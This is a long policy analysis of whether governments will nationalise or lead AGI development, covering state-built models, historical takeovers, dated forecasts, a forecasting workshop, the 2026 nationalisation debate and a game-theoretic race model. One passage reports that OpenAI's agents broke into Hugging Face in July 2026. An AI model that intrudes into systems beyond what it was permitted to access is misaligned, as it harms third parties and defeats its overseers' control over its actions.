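Chinese developers are close behind American ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on it, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 44, according to a comparison that Xiaomi cited and SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 39, but it is a cheap, fast model, so its score probably understates what the company can do.

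Index scores do not convert directly into time, but Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That estimate predates all the models above. Neither the index nor this estimate includes unreleased models, such as those at OpenAI.

China's leading AI developers compete hard on price, even though most of them publish their models, which can make the country's AI effort look like a common project. The Straits Times reports that shares in two rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, fell when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

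### Claims of a central AGI project

Some Western analysts believe China has a central AGI project, or may be hiding one. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the United States set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That recommendation is more urgent if China already has such a programme.

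Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city government and the science ministry helped to found in 2020. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reads the 2017 plan as announcing an intention to build AGI, and concluded from a study of Chinese papers published from 2018 to 2022 that the intention was genuine. Most of the papers concerned routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI.

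This is good evidence that the state pays for AGI research, but weak evidence of a crash programme. According to CSET, BIGAI has openly chosen not to build the very large language models behind most recent progress, and its director, Zhu Songchun, prefers other methods. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another approach, in which the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone combine large models with agents that learn from their surroundings. Officials plan to extend this approach nationwide, and CSET thinks it could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work. If one of these approaches worked, the state could gain a lead that tests of language models would not reveal, but nobody has yet shown such results.

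The word "AGI" is a poor guide to official plans. Qian notes in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that it has become a business buzzword in China and that Shanghai has an "AGI Bar". A count of Chinese organisations that use the term will therefore include many that have nothing to do with a state project.

The boldest claim is that a military site under construction near Beijing may hide an AGI data centre. Webster suggests this in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, though he accepts that the site is probably also a command centre. He admits that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a secret programme would conceal them. He is right about that, but it means the lack of evidence should not count for or against his idea.

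Many specialists doubt that China is racing to AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and the sceptic has the better case. Chinese leaders talk about AI mainly as a way to improve industry, and the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is about spreading it through the economy. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the US-China race largely a fiction, with the real race being among mostly American companies. That seems too strong now that DeepSeek has raised $22 billion and its founder says he wants AGI.

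Past mistakes are another reason for caution. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress. American intelligence agencies could not find the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman described in 2017. A small secret project is still possible, but a large one would need scarce chips and some of China's best researchers. The travel limits suggest officials think many of those researchers work for private companies. Chinese policy could also change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China might feel compelled to race if talk of a race takes hold.

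### Abu Dhabi's Falcon and G42

The United Arab Emirates offers a clearer example of a government that built its own model. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters. It immediately ranked first among openly available models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and its performance was between that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The government funded the institute and owned the result, so Falcon meets both conditions of the test, although it was far from AGI. But the institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon.

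Falcon fell far behind the frontier because the institute's main releases of 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters, though this made them cheap to run. Meanwhile, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. In 2025 G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. MGX, a state-backed fund that G42 helped to found, bought shares in OpenAI and xAI.

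The Emirates have plenty of money and energy but few AI researchers and a small home market, so hosting American companies and owning part of them gives the country a larger role than building another Falcon model would. The arrangement depends on US export licences for the chips.

### Switzerland's Apertus and South Korea's competition

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, in September 2025. They wanted a model that anyone could inspect and had little hope of matching the leading companies. They published the training data and methods as well as the parameters. The data covered over 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had objected. Switzerland could build Apertus because it already had the researchers and Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The wider programme behind the model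 had about 20 million francs in funding, not counting its time on Alps.

The number of arithmetic operations used in training gives a rough comparison of such models. For models of this type, that number is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of words that the model learns from. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The figures for the company models are Epoch AI's estimates.

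| State-built model | Operations | Company model of similar date | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (September 2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-4 took about five times as much computation as Falcon, while Grok 4 took about 80 times as much as Apertus. The two public projects had different aims and budgets, so the widening gap does not show a trend in any one government's effort. But the best-known public models grew slowly over these two years, while company models grew very fast.

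South Korea chose to fund a competition between companies to build AI models. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and NC AI, for a programme with a planned budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million). The government provides chips and data, tests the models about every six months and drops the weakest teams. It wants a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, built without relying on foreign models. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver and NC AI. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, which the judges thought broke the rule on independence.

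LG's K-EXAONE did best in that round. It scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index as it stood in January, when the leading model, from OpenAI, scored about 50. South Korea did not set up a state laboratory because it has strong electronics and internet companies. The programme gives the ministry some say over who receives support and for how long, but the companies build and own the models.

### European computing sites and a "CERN for AI"

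The European Union has concentrated on providing computers. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", public computing centres that start-ups and researchers can use. The largest European machine, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost around €500 million, which the EU and Germany shared. By comparison, xAI's original Colossus opened in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia chips. The strongest European developer, Mistral, is a private French company, though the French state's investment bank owns a small part of it.

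In February 2025 the European Commission proposed four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. At their planned rate of investment, the four big American companies would spend that much in less than two weeks. Each site would have about as many chips as Solstice, the US Energy Department's planned machine, and so would probably be much smaller than the largest company sites. The Commission expects private partners to pay much of the cost and to use the machines, so a company could end up training its model at a gigafactory.

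Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has compared these plans to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where European governments share accelerators that none could easily afford alone. European researchers had called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2018. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a much more ambitious version, a laboratory that would employ its own researchers to develop advanced and trustworthy AI and cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would be a government-led project if its member governments owned the models and decided what to train.

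The effort so far is much smaller. In November 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, a network to help scientists use AI, with €107 million for its pilot phase. It has no central laboratory and no plan to build AGI.

Supporters argue that a joint laboratory could do safety research that companies neglect and share the results with countries that have no frontier company. It would also stop European governments from spreading their money over many small machines. The comparison with CERN has weaknesses. A European AI laboratory would have to match the pay at Google and OpenAI, whereas CERN doesn't compete with companies for physicists because particle collisions have no commercial market. CERN can also spend ten years on one accelerator, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. The Human Brain Project also showed that a large European programme can go badly when it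 commits early to one scientific approach. A CERN for AI would be more likely to succeed at safety research or at an open model like Apertus, where it would not have to outspend the companies every year.

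## The argument that governments will take over AGI development

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any government had taken over a frontier AI company. Many people still expect this to happen, and their reasoning dates from before companies took the lead in AGI development. Tomasik used it when he wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk that the US military would "confiscate the project from Google or Facebook", and Bostrom used it in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*.

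Neither of them set the argument out step by step, but the conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. AGI has great military value.
2. Governments recognise this early enough to act.
3. They can find the leading projects.
4. They have the legal and practical power to take them.
5. Taking a project serves them better than buying from it.

Each step can be likely without making the conclusion likely. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

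Tomasik named three ways his prediction could fail. AI might improve so suddenly that nobody in government saw it coming, which would invalidate the second step of his argument. The developers might stay hidden long enough to invalidate the third, though he thought better surveillance would make this harder. Or they might move to a country where no government could take them over, which would invalidate the fourth, though he doubted other countries would allow such a haven. He did not list the possibility that a government might see AGI coming, know who was building it, and be able to take it over, but still prefer to be a customer. However, he left some room for this when he concluded that governments would control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google".

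### Whether governments see AGI coming

Models well short of AGI already have military value, as the Pentagon's desire to have them on its classified networks shows. They may also become useful for breaking codes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so nobody can read secret messages with it yet, but it worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group.

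Military usefulness alone is not enough reason to expect a government takeover, because armed forces buy most of their useful equipment from companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. A government that believed this would have a reason not to let a company own such a system or sell it to others. No existing model comes close to giving anyone that advantage, so the claim remains untested.

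Bostrom was less sure that governments would recognise AGI in time. He thought officials might avoid the subject because it was associated with hype or cranks, and companies might lobby to protect a profitable business. Intelligence agencies might be too rigid to understand what outsiders could see, and political leaders might ignore good advice. He pointed out that President Roosevelt doubted the atomic bomb would work even after the Manhattan Project had reached full size.

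For a decade, US officials mostly thought AGI was far off. Washington now discusses it without embarrassment, and the president has set up a "Super Intelligence Force". The lobbying Bostrom feared is real, since Trump reportedly put off an executive order on AI in May 2026 after technology leaders called him. Officials have clearly recognised the dangers of current models, especially in cybersecurity, but they might not recognise a system about to start an intelligence explosion.

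Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more confident in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter (KatjaGrace, 2014). He thought a company that came to dominate the economy through AI would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize other people's. He would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared when human-level AI looked plausible. His main exception, like Tomasik's first, was a rapid and unexpected jump in what AI can do.

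Such a jump would leave governments little time to act. Almost three years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the US Army's takeover of the bomb project. If AI research were moving at ten times its present speed, three years would bring thirty years of progress at today's rate, and a three-month delay would bring two and a half years of it. Officials can act faster than they did in 1939. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, but it did that with a letter. Absorbing a company with thousands of staff would take much longer.

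### Finding the leading projects

Bostrom expected projects that needed a lot of equipment, such as an attempt to copy a human brain in software, to be easier to monitor. But AI research, he wrote, "requires only a personal computer", and people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to watch individuals, whom they could trace through their papers, conference talks, forum posts and contacts. A secret project might pose as ordinary software development. Only highly skilled analysts who read its code would notice, so an agency could check just a few suspects this way.

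The leading projects turned out to be easy to find because they need enormous data centres, which outsiders can spot in satellite images. Bostrom did not expect them to be found this way. Tomasik's second exception, the hidden project, now looks very unlikely for a leading developer that uses current methods.

Besides finding the right company, officials need to know which of its models matters. They could track every data centre by satellite and still miss the training run that produced AGI. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. A government would most want to know about these models, but its testers usually see a model only when it is close to release.

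Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, calls Bostrom's picture politically naive because it assumes that technology companies are not already part of the national security system. The criticism was only partly fair to a book published in 2014, the year Google promised DeepMind's founders that it would keep their technology out of military use. It applies much better to 2026, when most leading American developers had agreements with the Pentagon. But close ties also weaken the case for expecting a takeover, because an agency that already works inside a company has less reason to seize it.

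### The power to take a company

American presidents have taken over private industries before, but mostly when Congress had given them the authority. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law, and the government compensated the owners until it gave the railways back in 1920. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he could not do this without authority from Congress.

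No current law clearly lets a president take ownership of an AI company. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act's remaining powers let the president demand products and direct supplies. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, about 15 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

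The practical obstacles may be harder to overcome. A government that seized a company's offices and files could not make its researchers do good work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, as it had the legal right to do, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. OpenAI also rents most of its computers, so a government that took over the company would still need Microsoft, Oracle and others to keep supplying it.

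Companies would also find it hard to move abroad. A developer could move its headquarters but not its data centres, and it would need an American export licence to take the best chips with it. The US government is therefore in a strong position to stop a company from working, as it showed when it restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days, but it has not shown that it could take over a company and keep it running.

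### Taking the project or buying from it

The last step in the argument has the weakest support so far. The Pentagon can run several companies' models on its own networks, while private investors pay for data centres, salaries and failed experiments. If the government took over a company, it would have to compensate the owners and cover those costs itself. It would probably lose some staff, and it could no longer turn to a competitor if the company fell behind.

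A takeover makes sense only if exclusive control is worth more than all of that. Security is one possible reason it might be. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that frontier AI research is open to spying and sabotage, particularly by China, and sets out how a national project might work, from the physical protection of data centres to ownership, funding and chain of command. Companies probably can't defend themselves against a determined foreign intelligence service without help. But the Pentagon has long imposed security rules on private manufacturers of fighter jets without owning the companies, and it could do the same for AI developers.

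A better reason for a government to take over AGI development is to get exclusive access to the technology. A company that sells to everybody can't give its own government a lasting lead. A government might also refuse to let a private company control a system that could overpower its armed forces. If AGI turned out to be that powerful, buying access to it would no longer be enough for a government.

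Bostrom has since proposed a plan that doesn't involve nationalisation. Investors would own a company called AGI Corp, and cooperating governments would help it develop AGI first and gain a big lead. People all over the world might be able to buy one class of shares, while citizens of countries that agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy others with different rights. Even rival powers could buy in, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country, which would give them some reason not to sabotage the company. This is a recommendation, so it doesn't contradict his earlier forecast, but it does show that he sees a workable alternative to state ownership.

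### Later versions with dates

Tomasik and Bostrom gave no dates, which makes their predictions hard to test. A prediction that governments will act once a condition is met is wrong only if the condition is met and they don't act. Until the condition is met, their inaction is weak evidence against the prediction.

In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that there will be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He compares AI to the atomic bomb, which the US government took seriously once most of the scientists believed it was within reach. He expects leading scientists, executives and officials to gradually reach a similar agreement about AGI, helped by frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. He also thinks China will probably have started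 a major effort of its own by then.

He imagines AI developers and cloud companies joining a national effort more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with Lockheed Martin, so his project would not necessarily involve confiscation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which looks like a mild version of the second kind of demonstration he described. The government responded with investigations, a voluntary accord and a coordinating body. This was a smaller reaction than one would expect from his argument, but the target was a company rather than a power grid, and his deadline has not passed.

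In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a Manhattan-style programme to acquire AGI. It wanted companies to do much of the work. It suggested that Congress give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the Pentagon give their supplies its highest priority rating. The programme would count as government-led if the government, rather than the companies, decided when training started and stopped. Congress did not set it up.

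The most detailed version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, China's leader starts to merge the country's AI research into one national effort in mid-2026. American officials consider nationalising the leading US company in 2027, but they settle for a close partnership that gives them a say in the company's main training and deployment decisions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant the scenario as one plausible future, so they did not expect every event to happen on schedule.

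| Prediction | Trigger or date | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik: the US military confiscates the leading project | Private AI research threatens national security | Officials see a threat, but have confiscated nothing |
| Bostrom: governments try to nationalise projects | A project seems close to an intelligence explosion | Officials have not publicly treated any project this way |
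| *AI 2027*: China starts to merge its AI research | Mid-2026 | Date has passed with no public sign of a merger |
| *AI 2027*: US officials share control of the leading company | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project exists | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

Only the prediction about China has clearly failed to come true by its date, since DeepSeek and its rivals still compete for customers and raise money separately. Tomasik's prediction is a borderline case because it depends on what "threatens national security" means. If the phrase covers the cyber abilities of the 2026 models, the condition has been met and the US government chose a milder response. If it means something closer to AGI, the condition has not yet been met.

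### The 2025 workshop

In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney tried to quantify the likelihood of a government-led project. Their 11 participants, on average, gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build the first system to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States builds one by the end of 2035.

An experiment could in principle test the tenfold standard. Some research teams would work for ten weeks with no AI newer than 2022, and others would work for one week with the new system. The system would meet the standard if independent judges, who did not know which teams had used it, found the results equally good.

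The participants first made their estimates alone. They then saw each other's figures and reasons under pseudonyms, studied historical data, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates. The final estimates averaged 40% among the five policy experts and 28% among the six professional forecasters. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all available information. The average range ran from 11% to 61%, so the participants regarded 34% as a very rough figure.

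They also divided the total among five forms that the project could take.

| Form of project | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government need not choose one company | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Voluntary contract with one company | 9% | The company gets money and some legal protection | Congress may be slow to provide the money |
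| A single government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the staff | Public laboratories are far behind in computing and talent |
| Nationalisation partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A rival's advance could demand quick action | Companies already want to build the system |

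The two most coercive forms, nationalisation and compulsion, add up to only 7%, about a fifth of the total. The participants therefore thought that if the government led such a project, the companies would probably join willingly. One participant noted that OpenAI had promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

These figures leave out much of what Tomasik had in mind, because seizing a finished system does not count as a government-led project. The chance that the US government ends up controlling an early AGI is therefore higher than the chance that it leads the project to build one. Several participants thought officials might care more about later, more striking systems. One expected companies to pass the tenfold mark "without any government attention".

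The participants gave a 46% chance that, if a government-led project succeeded, the military or intelligence agencies would control it rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. National security was the main reason to start such a project, which made military control more likely. But the Energy Department has more large computers, and military control might exclude foreign researchers.

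Only 11 of the 26 people invited to the workshop accepted, so the group was small and self-selected. The discussion changed few minds, as participants' first estimates closely predicted their final ones (R² = 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI", though that is a somewhat different question. No government-led project had publicly begun by December 2026, more than a year after the workshop. For anyone who expects the tenfold system within two or three years, an estimate below 34% is probably now more reasonable, because a slow-moving government has less time left to organise a project.

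### Why the choice of historical comparison matters

Forecasters often begin by asking how frequently something happened in similar cases, but deciding which cases are similar is hard. Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted their 35 American innovations into five classes, each sharing one feature with advanced AI.

| Class of innovation | Shared feature | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Very high cost | 78% |
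| Ambitious scientific technologies | Difficult, with an uncertain payoff | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both helpful and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Useful, and profitable, in many industries | 40% |
| Historically significant AI models | The same field | 23% |

The simple average of the five is 52%. Participants also had a statistical tool that estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the chance of government leadership, then predicted that chance for a technology with all five features. With every class weighted equally, it gave 59%, with a range from 21% to 88%. The range is wide because 35 cases are too few to separate the effects of five features.

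Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing these data, but their final average of 34% was still lower than the share in every class except AI. Giving past AI models 80% of the weight and megaprojects 20% would produce the same figure. Equal weights would produce about 50%, and the data don't show which weighting is right.

Governments led most megaprojects largely because they had more money than anyone else. Since 2020 companies have paid for AI computing on a larger scale than Apollo, so the high cost of AGI no longer gives much reason to expect a state project, and the 78% for megaprojects is a poor guide. Most of the models in the AI class had little military importance when they appeared, so we can't infer from companies' past leadership what a government would do about a system that could decide a war. The 57% for dual-use technologies is probably the better guide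 if military value starts to drive policy, though that class contains few cases.

None of the 35 innovations came from a company that the government nationalised partway through the work. This suggests nationalisation is unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since a set of 35 cases could easily include no examples of something that happens once in fifty.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Calls to nationalise AI companies became common in 2026, but mostly for different reasons than the early writers expected. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, asks who will own and benefit from a technology that he says will change everyone's life. He proposes a tax, paid in stock, that would give the public half the companies' shares. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further. It says executives who predict enormous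 job losses have little reason to object if the public takes part of their companies in return.

Others want the government to take control because they think the technology is dangerous. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and proposes that the government use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying their owners, which neither the current act nor the Constitution allows. Many readers had mistaken his original column for a call to bail the companies out, partly because France paid owners large sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s.

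Ackerman also attacks a draft law, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. But it is reasonable to ask why the company being regulated should propose the threshold.

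In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) would nationalise the two companies only after they failed commercially. They argue that both companies began by promising to put humanity's interests first and then gave in to the market. Early writers imagined a state seizing a company at the height of its success. A takeover after a financial collapse would be cheaper and meet less resistance, and it could happen long before AGI.

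Critics see a risk that the public would pay for private losses. Fortune (2026) described a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year as "a bailout in a blazer". It made a partial exception for Anthropic, which was heading for its first profitable quarter in June. The objection applies much more to shares the government buys than to shares it receives as a tax.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, whereas competition lets people discover what works by trying it. Japan's Fifth Generation project is good evidence for his view, because the state chose one approach and kept to it for a decade. But this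 evidence applies to governments that direct research, and a government that merely collected dividends would not have to choose an approach. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation to government ownership.

The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, like Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, objects to the government being both regulator and investor. He predicts "cronyism", according to Fortune (2026), and adds that a government that owned the models could use them for propaganda. This danger would grow with the size of the government's stake and the models' abilities, so it would be greatest for AGI.

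The left is divided too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that companies designed AI to make labour cheaper and to concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. Meyerson (2026) recalls the American socialist Michael Harrington's remark that "any idiot can nationalize a company", and that the real question is whether he can socialise it. Meyerson argues that President Trump's stakes in Intel and other companies have given him more influence without giving the public any.

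Company leaders have taken the possibility seriously. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman speculated publicly in March 2026 about a government takeover of AI companies, though he said he did not know whether it would happen. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs and refused to help the military was inviting nationalisation. Palantir would benefit if other developers worked more closely with the Pentagon. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that a limited public stake could help the companies, because many people no longer trust them.

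Support for public ownership now crosses party lines (The Next Web, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned Republicans that a future Democratic government would use any new powers over AI against them. Republicans may take that warning more seriously now that Democrats have won control of Congress.

The companies are asking for a different kind of government control. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block training runs and releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to Axios, Sacks replied that Amodei's plan would protect large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Congress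 could partly address this objection by applying the rules only to the largest training runs, although small models carry risks too.

A law of this kind would let the government stop training without having to buy or run the companies. It would satisfy people who want a takeover because they fear an accident, but not those who want the public to own the profits, or a government that wanted AGI for itself.

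## Which early analyses of an AGI race still hold

Amodei has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. This would weaken a race dynamic, the pressure on rival developers to cut safety work to finish first. Writers on AGI worried about this pressure long before companies took the lead, and many imagined the rivals as governments. How well their analyses apply now depends on whether the conclusions assume that the racers are states. Some arguments assume only that several teams want to finish first, while others rely on conditions specific to states, such as nuclear weapons and the lack of any higher authority to enforce an agreement.

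### A model of rival teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between "teams", which could be governments, companies or anyone else. The model has four quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between zero and a maximum called μ (the Greek letter mu), with all values equally likely. When μ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
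- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who builds a successful AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

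The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own, for each of three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own (no information); each team knows only its own (private information); or every team knows everyone's (public information). Armstrong and his co-authors thought the first condition was close to the situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

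In the no-information case, suppose all teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster. This lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects cancel when s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

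With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The paper's formulas give these results for all three conditions when μ = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
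| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in all these cases. So does knowledge of capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams but 0.5% for five, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

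Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the model's conclusions don't depend on the racers being states.

### The model applied to companies

Companies differ from states in ways that would change the model's numbers. For example, they can share investors. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, owns shares in both OpenAI and xAI, and Google owns part of Anthropic while developing rival models. An investor with equal stakes in two companies has little reason to care which one wins. If shared ownership reduced enmity from 1 to 0.5, teams in a five-team race would raise their safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and teams in a two-team race would choose complete safety. But managers usually decide how much safety testing to do, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that founders can be bitter rivals whoever their investors are.

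Researchers also move between companies. They bring knowledge of how far their old employer has got, which moves the race towards public information, and methods that help the weaker company catch up. In the model, when information is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the safety level from 0.3 to 0.1, so narrowing the gap makes the leader less careful. But researchers may also bring better safety techniques, which the model ignores because it assumes that safety always slows development.

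Customers also affect the race, because AI companies sell products along the way, whereas the model has only a single prize at the end. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, describes how competition could produce a "race to the top". Companies might examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference, which they often can't. Customers will soon notice if a coding assistant deletes their files, but they can't easily check how an AI system would behave if it had far more power.

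Legal liability could have a larger effect. In the model, the team that causes a disaster suffers no more than anyone else. Suppose a court would also make that team pay an amount L, where L = 1 equals the value to the team of a successful AI. The calculation used for the no-information case then gives a safety level of (L + μ(1 + L)/n)/(e + L), again with a maximum of 1. With μ, e and L all equal to 1, liability raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.7 for five teams and from 0.5 to 1 for two.

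Legal liability would do most to prevent disasters that are serious but survivable, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there would be no courts after human extinction. Liability is also much easier to use against companies than against states, which can usually refuse to appear in another country's courts.

The most important difference between a race among companies in the same country and a race among states is that the companies have a common government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom on safety, but that this is hard across borders. Congress could impose the same safety rules on every American developer, but no authority can impose them on both the United States and China.

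### Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed a dispute about whether governments could slow AI down. Some writers wanted regulation to give people more time to make intelligent machines safe. Others replied that competition between countries would make regulation fail, citing the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons and developed the comparison in a summary with Stuart Armstrong (2011).

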